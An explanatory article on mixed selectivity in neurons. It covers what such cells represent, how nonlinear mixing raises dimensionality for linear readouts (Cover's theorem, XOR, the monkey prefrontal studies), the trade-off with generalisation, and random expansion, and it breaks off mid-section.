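# Random Expansion and Mixed Selectivity: Do Neurons That Add Dimensions Represent Anything?

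## Mixed selectivity and the question it raises about representation

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on several independent variables, such as the colour and shape of an object, or a stimulus and the rule an animal must apply to it. Such neurons are common in the parts of the brain that support flexible behaviour, but it is hard to say what they represent. For example, one might fire strongly when a monkey sees a red circle or a blue square, and barely at all when it sees a red square or a blue circle.

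A neuron that fires for red circles and blue squares, but barely for red squares or blue circles, represents neither red nor circles. "Red circle or blue square" fits its firing exactly, but seems more like a list of when it fired than a meaning. Perhaps the neuron represents nothing, and matters only because other neurons combine its output with that of many others. Choosing between these descriptions requires neuroscience, to learn what such cells do and how other cells use their output, and philosophy, to work out what it takes for anything to represent.

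### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

A neuron is *selective* for a variable, such as a colour, a rule or a choice, if its response depends on that variable. It has *pure selectivity* if its response depends on only one variable. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if its response is a weighted sum of the effects of several variables, and *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if its response depends on several variables but is not a weighted sum of their separate effects. The table gives illustrative firing rates, in spikes per second, for four neurons.

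| Neuron | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (colour) | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear mixed | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Nonlinear mixed (one pairing) | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nonlinear mixed (the opening neuron) | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The linear mixed neuron starts from 5 spikes per second, gains 10 if the object is red and gains 5 if it is a circle. For any neuron that works like this, the rate for the red circle plus the rate for the blue square must equal the rate for the red square plus the rate for the blue circle, because each sum contains the starting rate twice and each gain once. Both sums are 25 for the linear mixed neuron, but they are 40 and 10 for the opening neuron, so no choice of starting rate and gains will reproduce the opening neuron's responses.

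The opening neuron also averages 12.5 spikes per second over red objects, over blue objects, over circles and over squares, so an experimenter who averaged over shapes to look for colour cells would miss it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) provides two measures that make this more precise. The *sensitivity* of a response r to a feature s is I(s; r)/H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r), the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that the response removes. The *specificity* of the response is I(s; r)/H(r), the share of the response's own variability that the feature accounts for. If the four pairings are equally frequent and the neuron has no noise, its sensitivity to colour is 0, and so is its sensitivity to shape. When shape is held fixed, its sensitivity to colour rises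 to 1, because it fires for red among circles and for blue among squares. For the full combination of colour and shape, its specificity is 1 because the combination determines whether it fires, and its sensitivity is one half because knowing whether it fires only narrows the four combinations to two.

Recordings are less clear-cut than the table, so researchers classify cells statistically. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe a method in *Mixed selectivity* that starts with a regression predicting a neuron's firing rate from a set of variables. If only one variable has a coefficient significantly different from zero, the neuron counts as pure; if several do, it counts as linear mixed. The researcher then adds products of the variables, such as colour times shape. If the larger model predicts the neuron's firing significantly better, the neuron counts as nonlinear mixed.

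How a neuron is classified depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is linear mixed if the two kinds of praise are separate variables and pure if the variable is praise in general, and both descriptions are valid. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, make the same point about a neuron that responds to the size and probability of a reward, which looks unmixed once the variable is the value of the action.

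The opening neuron has a close counterpart in a real experiment. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed two macaques a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, square or diamond. A blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward, and the other two pairings did not. They recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. By the end of training, selectivity for the pairing predominated over selectivity for colour or shape alone. A cell that fires for the two rewarded pairings has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but pure selectivity for expected reward. So the opening neuron may lack a name only because the experimenter's list of variables is incomplete. But an experimenter can always invent a variable to fit a neuron after the fact, and if such variables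 counted, every neuron would be pure.

### How a small circuit produces each form

Mixed selectivity needs only a simple circuit. Tye and colleagues describe one with three neurons, in which two input neurons, each selective for one variable, send current to a third. The third neuron is silent until the total current passes a threshold, above which its firing rate rises in proportion to the current. Suppose one input neuron fires for red and the other for circles. If only the colour input affects the third neuron's firing, that neuron is purely selective for colour.

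If each input delivers 10 units of current when active and the threshold is 0, the third neuron fires at 20 for a red circle, 10 for a red square or a blue circle, and 0 for a blue square. This is linear mixed selectivity. If the threshold is 15, the neuron fires at 5 for a red circle and 0 for the other three, because neither input can drive it alone. It now responds only to the conjunction of red and circle, so its selectivity is nonlinear, even though the wiring is the same.

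The opening neuron, which fires for red circles and blue squares, is harder to build. Whatever weights its two inputs have, the currents for the red circle and the blue square add up to the same total as those for the red square and the blue circle, by the same arithmetic as before, so the first two currents cannot both be larger than the other two. The cell needs an intermediate step, for example one neuron that fires only for red circles and another that fires only for blue squares, both exciting it. Tye and colleagues point out that input neurons may themselves be mixed, and that nonlinearity comes from a neuron's synapses and dendrites (the branches on which it receives its inputs) as well as from its firing threshold. Some of the intermediate step could therefore happen inside a single cell.

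They think linear mixed selectivity probably has a different origin. In their account, inputs that matter for an animal's survival grow stronger while less significant ones weaken or disappear, and the surviving connections keep the neuron in its linear range. Linear mixed neurons then typically result from abstraction, as with the cell that responds to praise however it arrives.

### Activity space and the linear readout

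Downstream neurons receive input from many cells at once, so it helps to describe the whole population. The standard description is a space with one axis per neuron, in which the firing rates of N neurons at any moment are the coordinates of a single point. Kaufman and colleagues set out the data much as in the table above, with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Each row is one neuron's response profile, and each column is the population's response to one condition, which is a point in the space. With only the colour neuron and the opening neuron as axes, the red circle is at (20, 20), the red square at (20, 5), the blue circle at (5, 5) and the blue square at (5, 20).

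A *linear readout* is a downstream unit that takes a weighted sum of the population's activity and may compare it with a threshold. With a threshold, it responds when w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N > θ, where the r's are firing rates, the w's are weights and θ is the threshold. The weights and threshold define a flat boundary through activity space (a line for two neurons, a plane for three), and the unit responds to points on one side of it. Changing them changes what the unit responds to, even when the neurons' firing rates stay the same. With a weight of 1 on the colour neuron, 0 on the opening neuron and a threshold of 12, the readout responds to red objects. Swapping the weights makes it respond to the red circle and the blue square. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 30, it responds only to the red circle, whose sum is 40, while the other objects' sums are at most 25.

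A readout can also recover a variable that no single neuron determines. Hacohen and Vishne (2024), in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give the example of two neurons that mix two features, X and Y. One neuron's rate is X/2 + Y/2, and the other's is X/2 − Y/2. Neither rate alone determines X, but the sum of the two rates is X, and their difference is Y.

### From named cells to cells that resist a name

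The earlier idea was pure selectivity, which Tye and colleagues trace to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who described cells in the primary visual cortex that responded to single features. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Horace Barlow argued in 1972 that a rather small number of active neurons, out of a very large and mostly silent population, cause our perceptions, and he collected cases of cells that reacted selectively to particular "trigger features". The best-known examples are the "grandmother cell" and the "Jennifer Aniston cell", which react to one familiar person. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Seldom-Studied Neurons May Be Essential for Most Brain Functions* describes the resulting picture as "a patchwork of highly specialized cells". In this picture, a cell for red might feed many processes, but it signalled red to all of them.

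This picture shaped how people analyzed their data. The neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano, in *This paper changed my life*, recalls learning to count the neurons that responded to a cue, treat those as the important ones and ignore the rest. A 2013 study of monkey prefrontal cortex by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues changed her mind. The idea that one neuron could do several jobs met resistance. Earl Miller of MIT told MIT News that it conflicted with the hope of understanding the brain by finding the one thing each neuron does. At a major meeting, someone accused one of the researchers who wrote *Mixed selectivity* of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

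Hacohen and Vishne describe a move from a "neuron doctrine", which treats the single cell as the basic unit of representation, to a "population doctrine", and they credit it partly to methods that record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Tye and colleagues now regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mainly at the input edges of the sensory systems and the output edges of the motor systems.

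There is little doubt that neurons mix variables, but how much of the mixing is nonlinear is less settled. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* used regression and found that a single variable best explained 48% of neurons and that 52% were mixed, but cautioned that task structure, noise and correlations among the variables all affect such figures. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. By contrast, the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats linear mixing as the marginal case, while Kaufman and colleagues cite linear mixing in several brain areas.

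### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

Whether a cell that we can't easily label can still represent something depends on what representing is. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the representation, such as the firing of one cell or of a whole population. The *content* is what the representation is about, which is what allows it to be correct or mistaken. In Hacohen and Vishne's example of a car's fuel gauge, the vehicle is the position of the needle and the content is the amount of fuel in the tank.

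Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation. Without it, nothing would separate a state that means "cat" from a state that merely tends to occur around cats and some other things. A fuel gauge stuck at full, for example, misrepresents the fuel when the tank is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The error is the mismatch between the content of the person's state, which is *cat*, and its target, which is the paper.

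Martínez shows the trouble with a toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both cause a certain state, then on this theory the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light". It can never be wrong, because anything that would have been a mistake becomes part of its content. This is the *disjunction problem*, and "red circle or blue square" invites the same suspicion. But being disjunctive doesn't by itself rule a content out. Hacohen and Vishne accept disjunctive contents, so a state that means "red or moving left" is correct about a green thing moving left. A theory has to give some reason, beyond the record of when the neuron fires, for including some items in the content and leaving others out.

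Martínez also separates the content question, which is what a given representation is about, from the status question, which is why a given state is a representation at all. Neural activity in a visual area may be a representation, for example, but the colour of a neuron surely is not. The philosopher William Ramsey's job description challenge belongs to the status question, because it requires a theory to show how a state functions as a representation and not merely as a cause.

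### Two answers about the opening neuron

One answer is that the neuron represents something complicated. Pohl and colleagues observe that a response with mixed selectivity is specific only to the combination of its features. Defenders of this answer hold that the neuron represents that combination, provided that the brain also uses the information. English has no convenient word for the combination, but it also lacks words for many shades of colour. On this view, the opening neuron differs from a cell for red only in that what it represents takes longer to describe.

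On the other answer, the neuron is a resource for readouts and has no content of its own. A readout for red circles can weight its activity, and so can a readout for some other division of the same objects, and neither depends on what the neuron stands for. It would not matter if the neuron's preference for those two pairings were an accident of wiring. If there is any content, it belongs to the population or to whatever the readouts compute.

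Both answers fit every number in the table, but they differ on what it would mean for the neuron to fire for a red square. If the neuron represents "red circle or blue square", that response misrepresents the object in view. If it represents nothing, the response is unusual and may cause a readout to produce a wrong output, but it isn't a misrepresentation.

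## How more dimensions help a linear readout

If the opening neuron is only a resource for readouts, it must let them do something they could not do with only cells for red and cells for circles. The standard example is *exclusive-or* (XOR), a response that occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the conditions are "the object is red" and "the object is a circle", an XOR unit responds to the red square and the blue circle, but not to the red circle, which meets both conditions, or the blue square, which meets neither.

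### Exclusive-or with two cells and with three

Suppose a linear readout receives input from two purely selective cells. The colour cell fires at 20 spikes per second for red and 5 for blue, and the shape cell fires at 20 for circles and 5 for squares. The readout can't compute XOR, for the same reason that two inputs alone could not produce the opening neuron. To compute XOR, it would have to put the red square and the blue circle above a threshold and the red circle and the blue square below it. No threshold can do this, because the readout's weighted sums for the first two objects add up to the same total as its sums for the other two, whatever the weights. In activity space, the four objects sit at the corners of a square, XOR groups the diagonally opposite corners, and no straight line separates the two diagonal pairs.

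A linear mixed cell doesn't help. Its rate is a weighted sum of the colour and shape effects, so a readout could do equally well without the cell by adjusting its other weights and its threshold. Plotted on three axes, the four objects still lie on a plane.

A nonlinear mixed cell does help, such as one that fires at 20 for the red circle and at 5 for everything else. If the colour, shape and mixed cells have weights of 1, 1 and −2, the sums are 15 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the red circle and the blue square, so a threshold of 10 yields XOR. The third cell moves the red circle off the plane of the other three points, so the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat boundary can separate any group of a tetrahedron's corners from the rest, so a linear readout of the same three cells can produce every other grouping of the four objects as well.

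The two pure cells already identified each object exactly, so the third cell changed only the format of the information about which object was present. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, compare this with the retina, which holds everything needed to recognise an object but in a form that only complex circuits can use. They use the linear readout as a conservative benchmark because a single unit can compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold.

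They also conclude that the activity of any one mixed cell "doesn't mean anything by itself", since only the other neurons' activity can disambiguate it. That fits the opening neuron but not the cell in this example, which has an obvious label, "red circle", and still adds the extra dimension. The readout needs a response that isn't a weighted sum of the other neurons' responses, whether or not that response has a label.

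### Counting dichotomies

A *dichotomy* divides a set of conditions into those a readout should respond to and those it should not. Four objects have 2⁴ = 16 dichotomies, because each object can go into either class. A linear readout of only the colour and shape cells can implement 14 of them. Two of these put all four objects in the same class, eight single out one object to respond to or to ignore, and four follow colour or shape alone. The remaining two dichotomies are XOR and its negation, as *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) shows in its analysis of two-input functions.

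The loss is only two out of 16 with two variables, but it grows quickly as variables are added. The table shows how many functions a linear readout can compute when its only input is one purely selective cell for each two-valued variable.

| Variables | Conditions | All dichotomies | Available to a linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
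| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 |

The available share falls from 88% to 41%, then to 3%, and then to about 0.002%.

A formula that usually goes under the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, relates this count to the number of dimensions. For P points in N dimensions, the number of dichotomies that a flat boundary through the origin can achieve is

C(P, N) = 2 Σ (k = 0 to N−1) of "P−1 choose k".

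The points must be in *general position*, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) already states the theorem and credits it to several earlier authors. If a readout has a threshold, its boundary need not pass through the origin. The formula still applies if we treat the threshold as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which adds one dimension.

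The colour and shape cells therefore give N = 3, and C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14. With the nonlinear cell, N = 4 and C(4, 4) = 2(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16. For three binary variables, N = 4 and P = 8, and the formula gives 128, but the true count is 104. The eight conditions are the corners of a cube, and the four corners of any face lie in one plane, so the points aren't in general position and the formula gives only an upper limit.

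Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding points one at a time. Each dichotomy of the old points falls into one of two groups. If some boundary that achieves it passes through the new point, then a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, and one dichotomy becomes two. Otherwise the new point can only go on one side. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the first group has C(P, N−1) members, and

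C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

With the colour and shape cells, a linear readout can produce all eight dichotomies of the red circle, red square and blue circle. In six of them, the boundary can pass through the blue square's point, so the blue square can be put on either side. The other two separate the red circle from the red square and blue circle. In those two, the blue square has to join the red square and blue circle, because grouping it with the red circle would be XOR. The total for all four stimuli is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14.

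A linear readout of P conditions in N dimensions can implement every dichotomy when N is at least P, and exactly half of them when P = 2N, which is why Cover puts the capacity of a linear threshold unit at two random patterns per adjustable weight. For 24 conditions, 24 dimensions allow all 16,777,216 dichotomies, 12 dimensions allow half, and 8 dimensions allow at most 781,312, which is less than 5%.

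Pure selectivity keeps the number of dimensions low no matter how many cells there are. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with k values each, which gives k² combinations. Cells selective for only one of the variables can span at most 2k − 1 dimensions, including the one for the threshold. For k = 10, that is 19 dimensions for 100 conditions. Nonlinear cells can add many more dimensions only if they differ, since a thousand copies of the red-circle cell would add just one.

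### Measuring dimensionality

For noiseless points, dimensionality is the *rank* of the matrix that has a row for each neuron and a column for each condition, which is the number of independent directions that the responses span. Some researchers count the threshold's dimension and others don't. Noise in real recordings inflates the rank. If four points lie on a plane, averaging over a limited number of trials will place them slightly off it, and the measured rank will be the maximum possible. Fusi and colleagues point out that a boundary that relies on this displacement will fail on new trials. One remedy is to use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the responses vary most, then discard every direction whose variance is no larger than the noise.

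The *participation ratio* needs no such cut-off. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components. It is 3 when three components share the variance equally, and close to 1 when one component dominates. The colour and shape cells have a participation ratio of 2. Adding the red-circle cell raises it only to about 2.1, because the third component carries just 6% of the variance, even though a linear readout needs that component to compute XOR. So the participation ratio can be almost unaffected by a dimension that a readout depends on. Similarly, in the network model of *Passing the Message*, the effective dimensionality of the responses tracked the ability to compute nonlinear functions only in the first few modules.

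*Shattering dimensionality* measures more directly what a linear readout can do. It is the average accuracy of linear decoders trained on all the dichotomies, or often only on those that split the conditions evenly, and tested on trials not used in training. This average can be high even when one of the tasks is impossible for a linear decoder. The four objects, for example, have three even splits, by colour, by shape and by XOR. A decoder reading the two pure cells can get the first two entirely right and can get three of the four objects right on XOR, so the average can reach 92%. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* found that shattering dimensionality was near its maximum in every cortical region examined, while another measure of dimensionality was higher in cognitive regions than elsewhere. The two results don't conflict, because the measures describe different properties of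 the same activity.

A third approach is to count the dichotomies that a decoder can carry out on held-out trials. This count reflects the direction of the noise as well as its size. Fusi and colleagues describe three neurons whose rates rise and fall together from trial to trial, and this shared fluctuation is larger than the differences between three conditions. A decoder can still carry out all eight dichotomies because the fluctuation is at right angles to the directions that separate the conditions, which a comparison of variances would miss.

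The number of distinct conditions also limits the dimensionality, and which conditions count as distinct is partly a matter of judgement. In a reaching experiment with 27 target directions, the limit is about nine rather than 27 if the neurons respond in nearly the same way to the directions in each group of three neighbours.

Researchers who agree about the brain can still disagree about dimensionality, because the word has two meanings. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, compares neural activity to a sheet of paper folded into a crane: the sheet is two-dimensional, but the crane occupies three dimensions. Similarly, the activity of more than 100 grid cells, which help rats navigate, lies mostly within about six dimensions but forms the surface of a doughnut, which is two-dimensional. Perich calls two the *intrinsic* dimensionality and six the *embedding* dimensionality,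 and considers both valid. For a linear readout, the embedding dimensionality is the one that matters, because the readout divides activity patterns with a flat boundary and can't unfold the surface.

### Dimensionality in the monkey prefrontal cortex

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, counted dichotomies in recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the other three, with a delay after each. It then took one of two memory tests, which alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition test, the monkey watched a second sequence and released a bar if the two sequences matched. In the recall test, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Four first objects, three second objects and two tests make 24 conditions.

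The researchers recorded 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, not all at the same time, and combined them into one population. Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to a certain object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded to either of two objects when it came second, but mostly in recall blocks and after one particular first object.

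Decoders could identify the test and both objects with close to 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed each cell's ordinary selectivity for the test by adding noise that made its average response the same for recall and recognition but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder reading the whole population could still identify the upcoming test at better than chance. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and improved as the monkey saw more objects. It also improved with more neurons. Results were similar for the identities of the two objects.

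A linear decoder can tell recall from recognition better than chance even when each cell's average response is the same for both. Any weighted sum of such cells also has equal averages, but this rules out only perfect performance. For example, the sum could be +1 for 11 of the 12 recall conditions and −11 for the twelfth, with the signs reversed for recognition. Both averages are 0, and a threshold at 0 classifies 22 of the 24 conditions correctly. Before any object has appeared, there are only two conditions, one for each test, so equal averages mean identical responses and the decoder cannot tell the tests apart. This fits the rise in accuracy over the trial.

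Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of the number of dichotomies that a linear decoder could achieve. If all 2²⁴ are achievable, the estimate is 24. Below the maximum, the conversion is less exact. For example, the 14 dichotomies available from the colour and shape cells would give 3.8 dimensions, whereas Cover's count gives 3. In the delay after the first object, when there were 8 conditions, the estimate reached 8. In the delay after the second object, it reached 24, while the estimate for simulated purely selective cells with the same amount of noise stayed below 8.

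The figure of 24 depends on more cells than the researchers recorded. They created extra ones by relabelling the objects, so that a recorded cell's responses to objects A, B, C and D became a new cell's responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this did not add artificial dimensions, but the method assumes that a larger sample of the cortex would contain such cells. They also found that typical responses were spread over many conditions and that the most selective cells contributed little to the high dimensionality. It therefore did not come from highly specialised cells with simple labels, each responding to just one of the 24 conditions.

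In the most cited result, the estimated dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The analysis covered only the recall test, where the monkeys made enough errors, and the 121 neurons with enough error trials. Differences in the number of trials, average firing rate or variability did not explain the drop. The monkeys had not simply forgotten the objects, as decoders identified both objects equally well on correct and error trials. The gap in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each cell's selectivity, but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

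So the combinations had weakened while the memory of each object survived. One would expect this if the monkey's own circuits rely on the combinations, but it doesn't show that they do. A lapse in attention or motivation could disturb the nonlinear responses and, separately, cause the wrong eye movement. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that the drop might come from inputs the experimenters didn't control, which vary from trial to trial and mix with task-relevant signals. The decoders also show only what a readout could extract. No one knows whether downstream neurons weight these cells similarly.

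To show that dimensionality plays a causal role, an experiment would have to change it and leave everything else alone. Fusi and colleagues report a step in that direction. In a drug study, a moderate dose of amphetamine sharpened the high-dimensional part of prefrontal activity, and a higher dose reversed the effect. But amphetamine also changes much else in the brain.

Silencing a brain area doesn't isolate the role of mixed cells either. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The mouse first saw black or white walls and, after a delay, had to turn towards the arm of the same colour. Since the matching arm could be on the left or right, the correct turn was an XOR of the remembered colour and the current layout. The researchers first used light to silence patches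 of cortex on some trials, which impaired the mice most when the patch was in the primary visual cortex, the retrosplenial cortex or the posterior parietal cortex. They then recorded from these areas and found cells that mixed the remembered colour with the current layout. These cells carried more information before correct choices than before errors, much as in the monkeys. But they were densest in the retrosplenial cortex and sparsest in the posterior parietal cortex, so the impairments can't be attributed to the loss of mixed cells alone.

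### What extra dimensions cost

A readout that can learn any dichotomy gets little help from the conditions it has already seen in classifying a new one. Suppose a learner knows the correct class for three of the four objects and must guess the fourth. With only the colour and shape cells, two of the eight possible sets of answers determine the fourth. This happens when the red circle is in one class and the red square and blue circle are in the other, so the blue square must join the latter two. With the tetrahedron, the three known answers never determine the fourth, because a flat boundary exists for either answer. Likewise, if a population reaches 24 dimensions for 24 conditions, a readout taught 23 of them could still assign the last one to either class.

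Cover calculated how often the training data leave a new pattern's class ambiguous when classes are assigned at random. With many weights, nearly every new pattern is ambiguous until the learner has seen about two patterns per weight. Beyond that, the ambiguous share is 1/(α − 1), where α is the number of patterns per weight, so half of new patterns are still ambiguous at α = 3. Cover's calculation leaves out the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the two classes, which gives the learner a default answer even when the data don't determine one. Whether that default is good depends on where the points lie.

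*Cross-condition generalisation* measures this. Researchers train a decoder on some conditions and test it on others. For example, they could train it to tell red from blue using only circles, then test it on squares. With the colour and shape cells, a boundary midway between the red circle and the blue circle puts a threshold of 12.5 on the colour cell, which works just as well for squares.

Adding the opening neuron to these two cells changes the result. It fires at 20 for the red circle and 5 for the blue circle, so the trained decoder gives it the same weight as the colour cell. The threshold on their sum, midway between the values for the two circles, is 25. The sum is 20 + 5 for the red square and 5 + 20 for the blue square. Both equal the threshold, so the decoder is at chance. If the opening neuron's higher rate were 35 instead of 20, the decoder would do worse than chance and systematically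 classify red squares as blue.

A weaker mixed response would avoid the problem. If the opening neuron's rates were 10 and 5 spikes per second, the decoder would classify both squares correctly, and a readout could still get XOR from that neuron. But its rates for the two classes of XOR would differ by only 5 spikes per second, so noise would blur them more easily. Discrimination and generalisation therefore trade off gradually, and a population can have a good deal of both.

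Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed the trade-off in 2013 for cells that mix two sources of information through random connections. They found that the balance depends on the fraction of input patterns to which each cell responds. The best fraction varied with the task, but it was close to one in ten in all the realistic cases they analysed. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* describes a model of smell in the locust in which the firing threshold has a comparable effect. Passing through a larger layer of cells brings similar odour patterns closer together and pushes dissimilar ones further apart, and the threshold determines how similar two patterns must be to be brought together.

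Wójcik and colleagues used the same contrast to build two models of how prefrontal cells might respond. Random mixed selectivity produced a high-dimensional arrangement that told conditions apart well but generalised poorly. Responses confined to what the task required produced a low-dimensional arrangement that generalised well but told conditions apart poorly. Linear mixed cells resemble the second model, because red adds the same amount to their firing rate whatever the shape. This is partly why *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* looked for linear mixed cells in the two regions where decoders generalised across both the content and the state of a social gaze.

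*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) applies cross-condition generalisation, which it credits to Bernardi and colleagues (2020), to human recordings from a task with prey and a predator. The researchers trained a decoder on activity related to one agent and tested it, without retraining, on activity related to another. Decoding carried over between some agents, but not to prey that the participant had not chosen. Training a new decoder for each agent could not have revealed this, because each decoder could have used a different direction in activity space.

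High dimensionality can also hurt when there are few training examples. Fusi and colleagues imagine two neurons, each driven by the sound at one ear, and a readout that must report which sound is louder. A readout trained on six noisy examples may learn a tilted boundary that fits those six but misclassifies many others. If the population first reduces the two firing rates to their difference, six examples are enough. This fits their view that the brain first discards irrelevant variation and then expands the remaining variables.

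### Reliability when neurons are noisy

Mixing can also protect a signal, even when the readout isn't linear. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes for stimuli with K features, each taking one of n values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values for O of the features, and every such combination has a neuron. Order 1 is pure selectivity. An order-2 code for colour and shape has one neuron for red circles, one for red squares, and so on.

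They then asked how far apart the responses to the two most similar stimuli are, because noise smaller than half that distance can't cause an error if the decoder is optimal. If Δ is this distance and E is the energy of a response (the sum of the squared firing rates), then Δ²/E = 2O/K, so for a given energy the distance grows with O. With colour and shape, each object activates two neurons in a pure code and one in an order-2 code. If an active neuron has a rate of 1, two objects that differ in one feature are √2 apart in either code, so the order-2 code achieves the same separation with half the energy. Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes often made orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes.

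Higher-order codes need more neurons. For K features with n values each, a code of order O needs "K choose O" × n^O neurons. With six features of ten values each, a pure code needs 60 neurons, an order-2 code needs 1,500 and a fully mixed code needs a million. Mixing also changes which errors are likely. In a pure code, the most likely confusion is between stimuli that differ in one feature, so a mistaken red circle will probably be decoded as a blue circle or a red square. In a fully mixed code, every stimulus is equally far from every other, so a mistaken red circle is just as likely to be decoded as a blue square. This equal spacing keeps the stimuli apart, but it also removes the information about which ones are similar, which a decoder needs to generalise.

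Other work seems to contradict this picture of robustness. Rigotti and colleagues argue that strongly nonlinear cells are more sensitive than purely selective ones to variation unrelated to the task, and they call nonlinear mixing both the most useful and the most fragile form of selectivity. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model in which adding noise reduced every form of selectivity, the more complex forms fastest. The model's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity.

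The two models differ in where the noise enters. Johnston and colleagues added it after the mixing, to the rates of the mixed cells, where well-separated responses can remain distinguishable despite it. In the reservoir model the noise was part of the input, so each cell combined it with the signals before any readout could average it away. A population of mixed cells can therefore transmit a clean signal reliably but process a noisy one poorly.

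## How random wiring produces mixed selectivity

A brain can produce cells that add dimensions without planned wiring or learning. If each cell in a large layer sums a few inputs with random weights and fires only above a threshold, many of the cells will have nonlinear mixed selectivity. This arrangement is called a *random expansion*, and each cell in the large layer is an *expansion unit*.

### One random unit, step by step

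Let x = (x₁, …, x_D) be the inputs, for example the activity of D purely selective cells. An expansion unit multiplies each input by a fixed random weight, adds the products, subtracts a threshold θ and applies a function φ to the result:

h = φ(w·x − θ),

where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D. A linear readout then takes a weighted sum of all the h's. Learning changes only the readout's weights. This keeps learning simple, because a rule that nudges each weight in proportion to the readout's error can find good values. Several readouts can also learn different tasks from the same layer without disturbing one another.

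The function φ has to be nonlinear. If φ(u) = u, every unit is a linear mixed cell, so even a million units that receive the colour and shape signals span only the two dimensions of those signals.

Now suppose two inputs each equal +1 or −1, such as color (red or blue) and shape (circle or square). Let φ(u) = max(u, 0), so that a unit's output is 0 below its threshold and rises linearly above it. Set θ = 0 and suppose the random draw gives w = (1, 0.5). The table shows this unit's response h, a readout that combines h with the two inputs, and the response of a step unit with the same weights, which outputs 1 if w·x is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

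| x₁, x₂ | w·x | h | 4h − 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ | Step unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| −, + | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −, − | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The readout equals x₁x₂, which is 1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ, so it computes XOR with the sign reversed.

Rectified units have mixed selectivity for almost any choice of weights. The response max(u, 0) equals half of u plus half of |u|. The u term is linear, so any product of the inputs must come from |u|. For two inputs of ±1 and u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, |u| equals the larger weight's size plus or minus the smaller weight's size times x₁x₂, with a plus if the weights have the same sign. Every such unit's response therefore contains some of the product x₁x₂ unless one of its weights is exactly zero, which practically never happens when weights are drawn at random from a continuous range.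 The amount can be tiny, however. With weights of 1 and 0.01, the product contributes only 0.005 to the response, and a little noise would hide it.

### When randomness is not enough

The step unit in the table fires whenever x₁ is positive, so it copies the first input. Any step unit with two such inputs and a threshold of zero copies the input whose weight is larger in magnitude, or reverses it if that weight is negative, so adding more of these units only adds more copies, some of them reversed.

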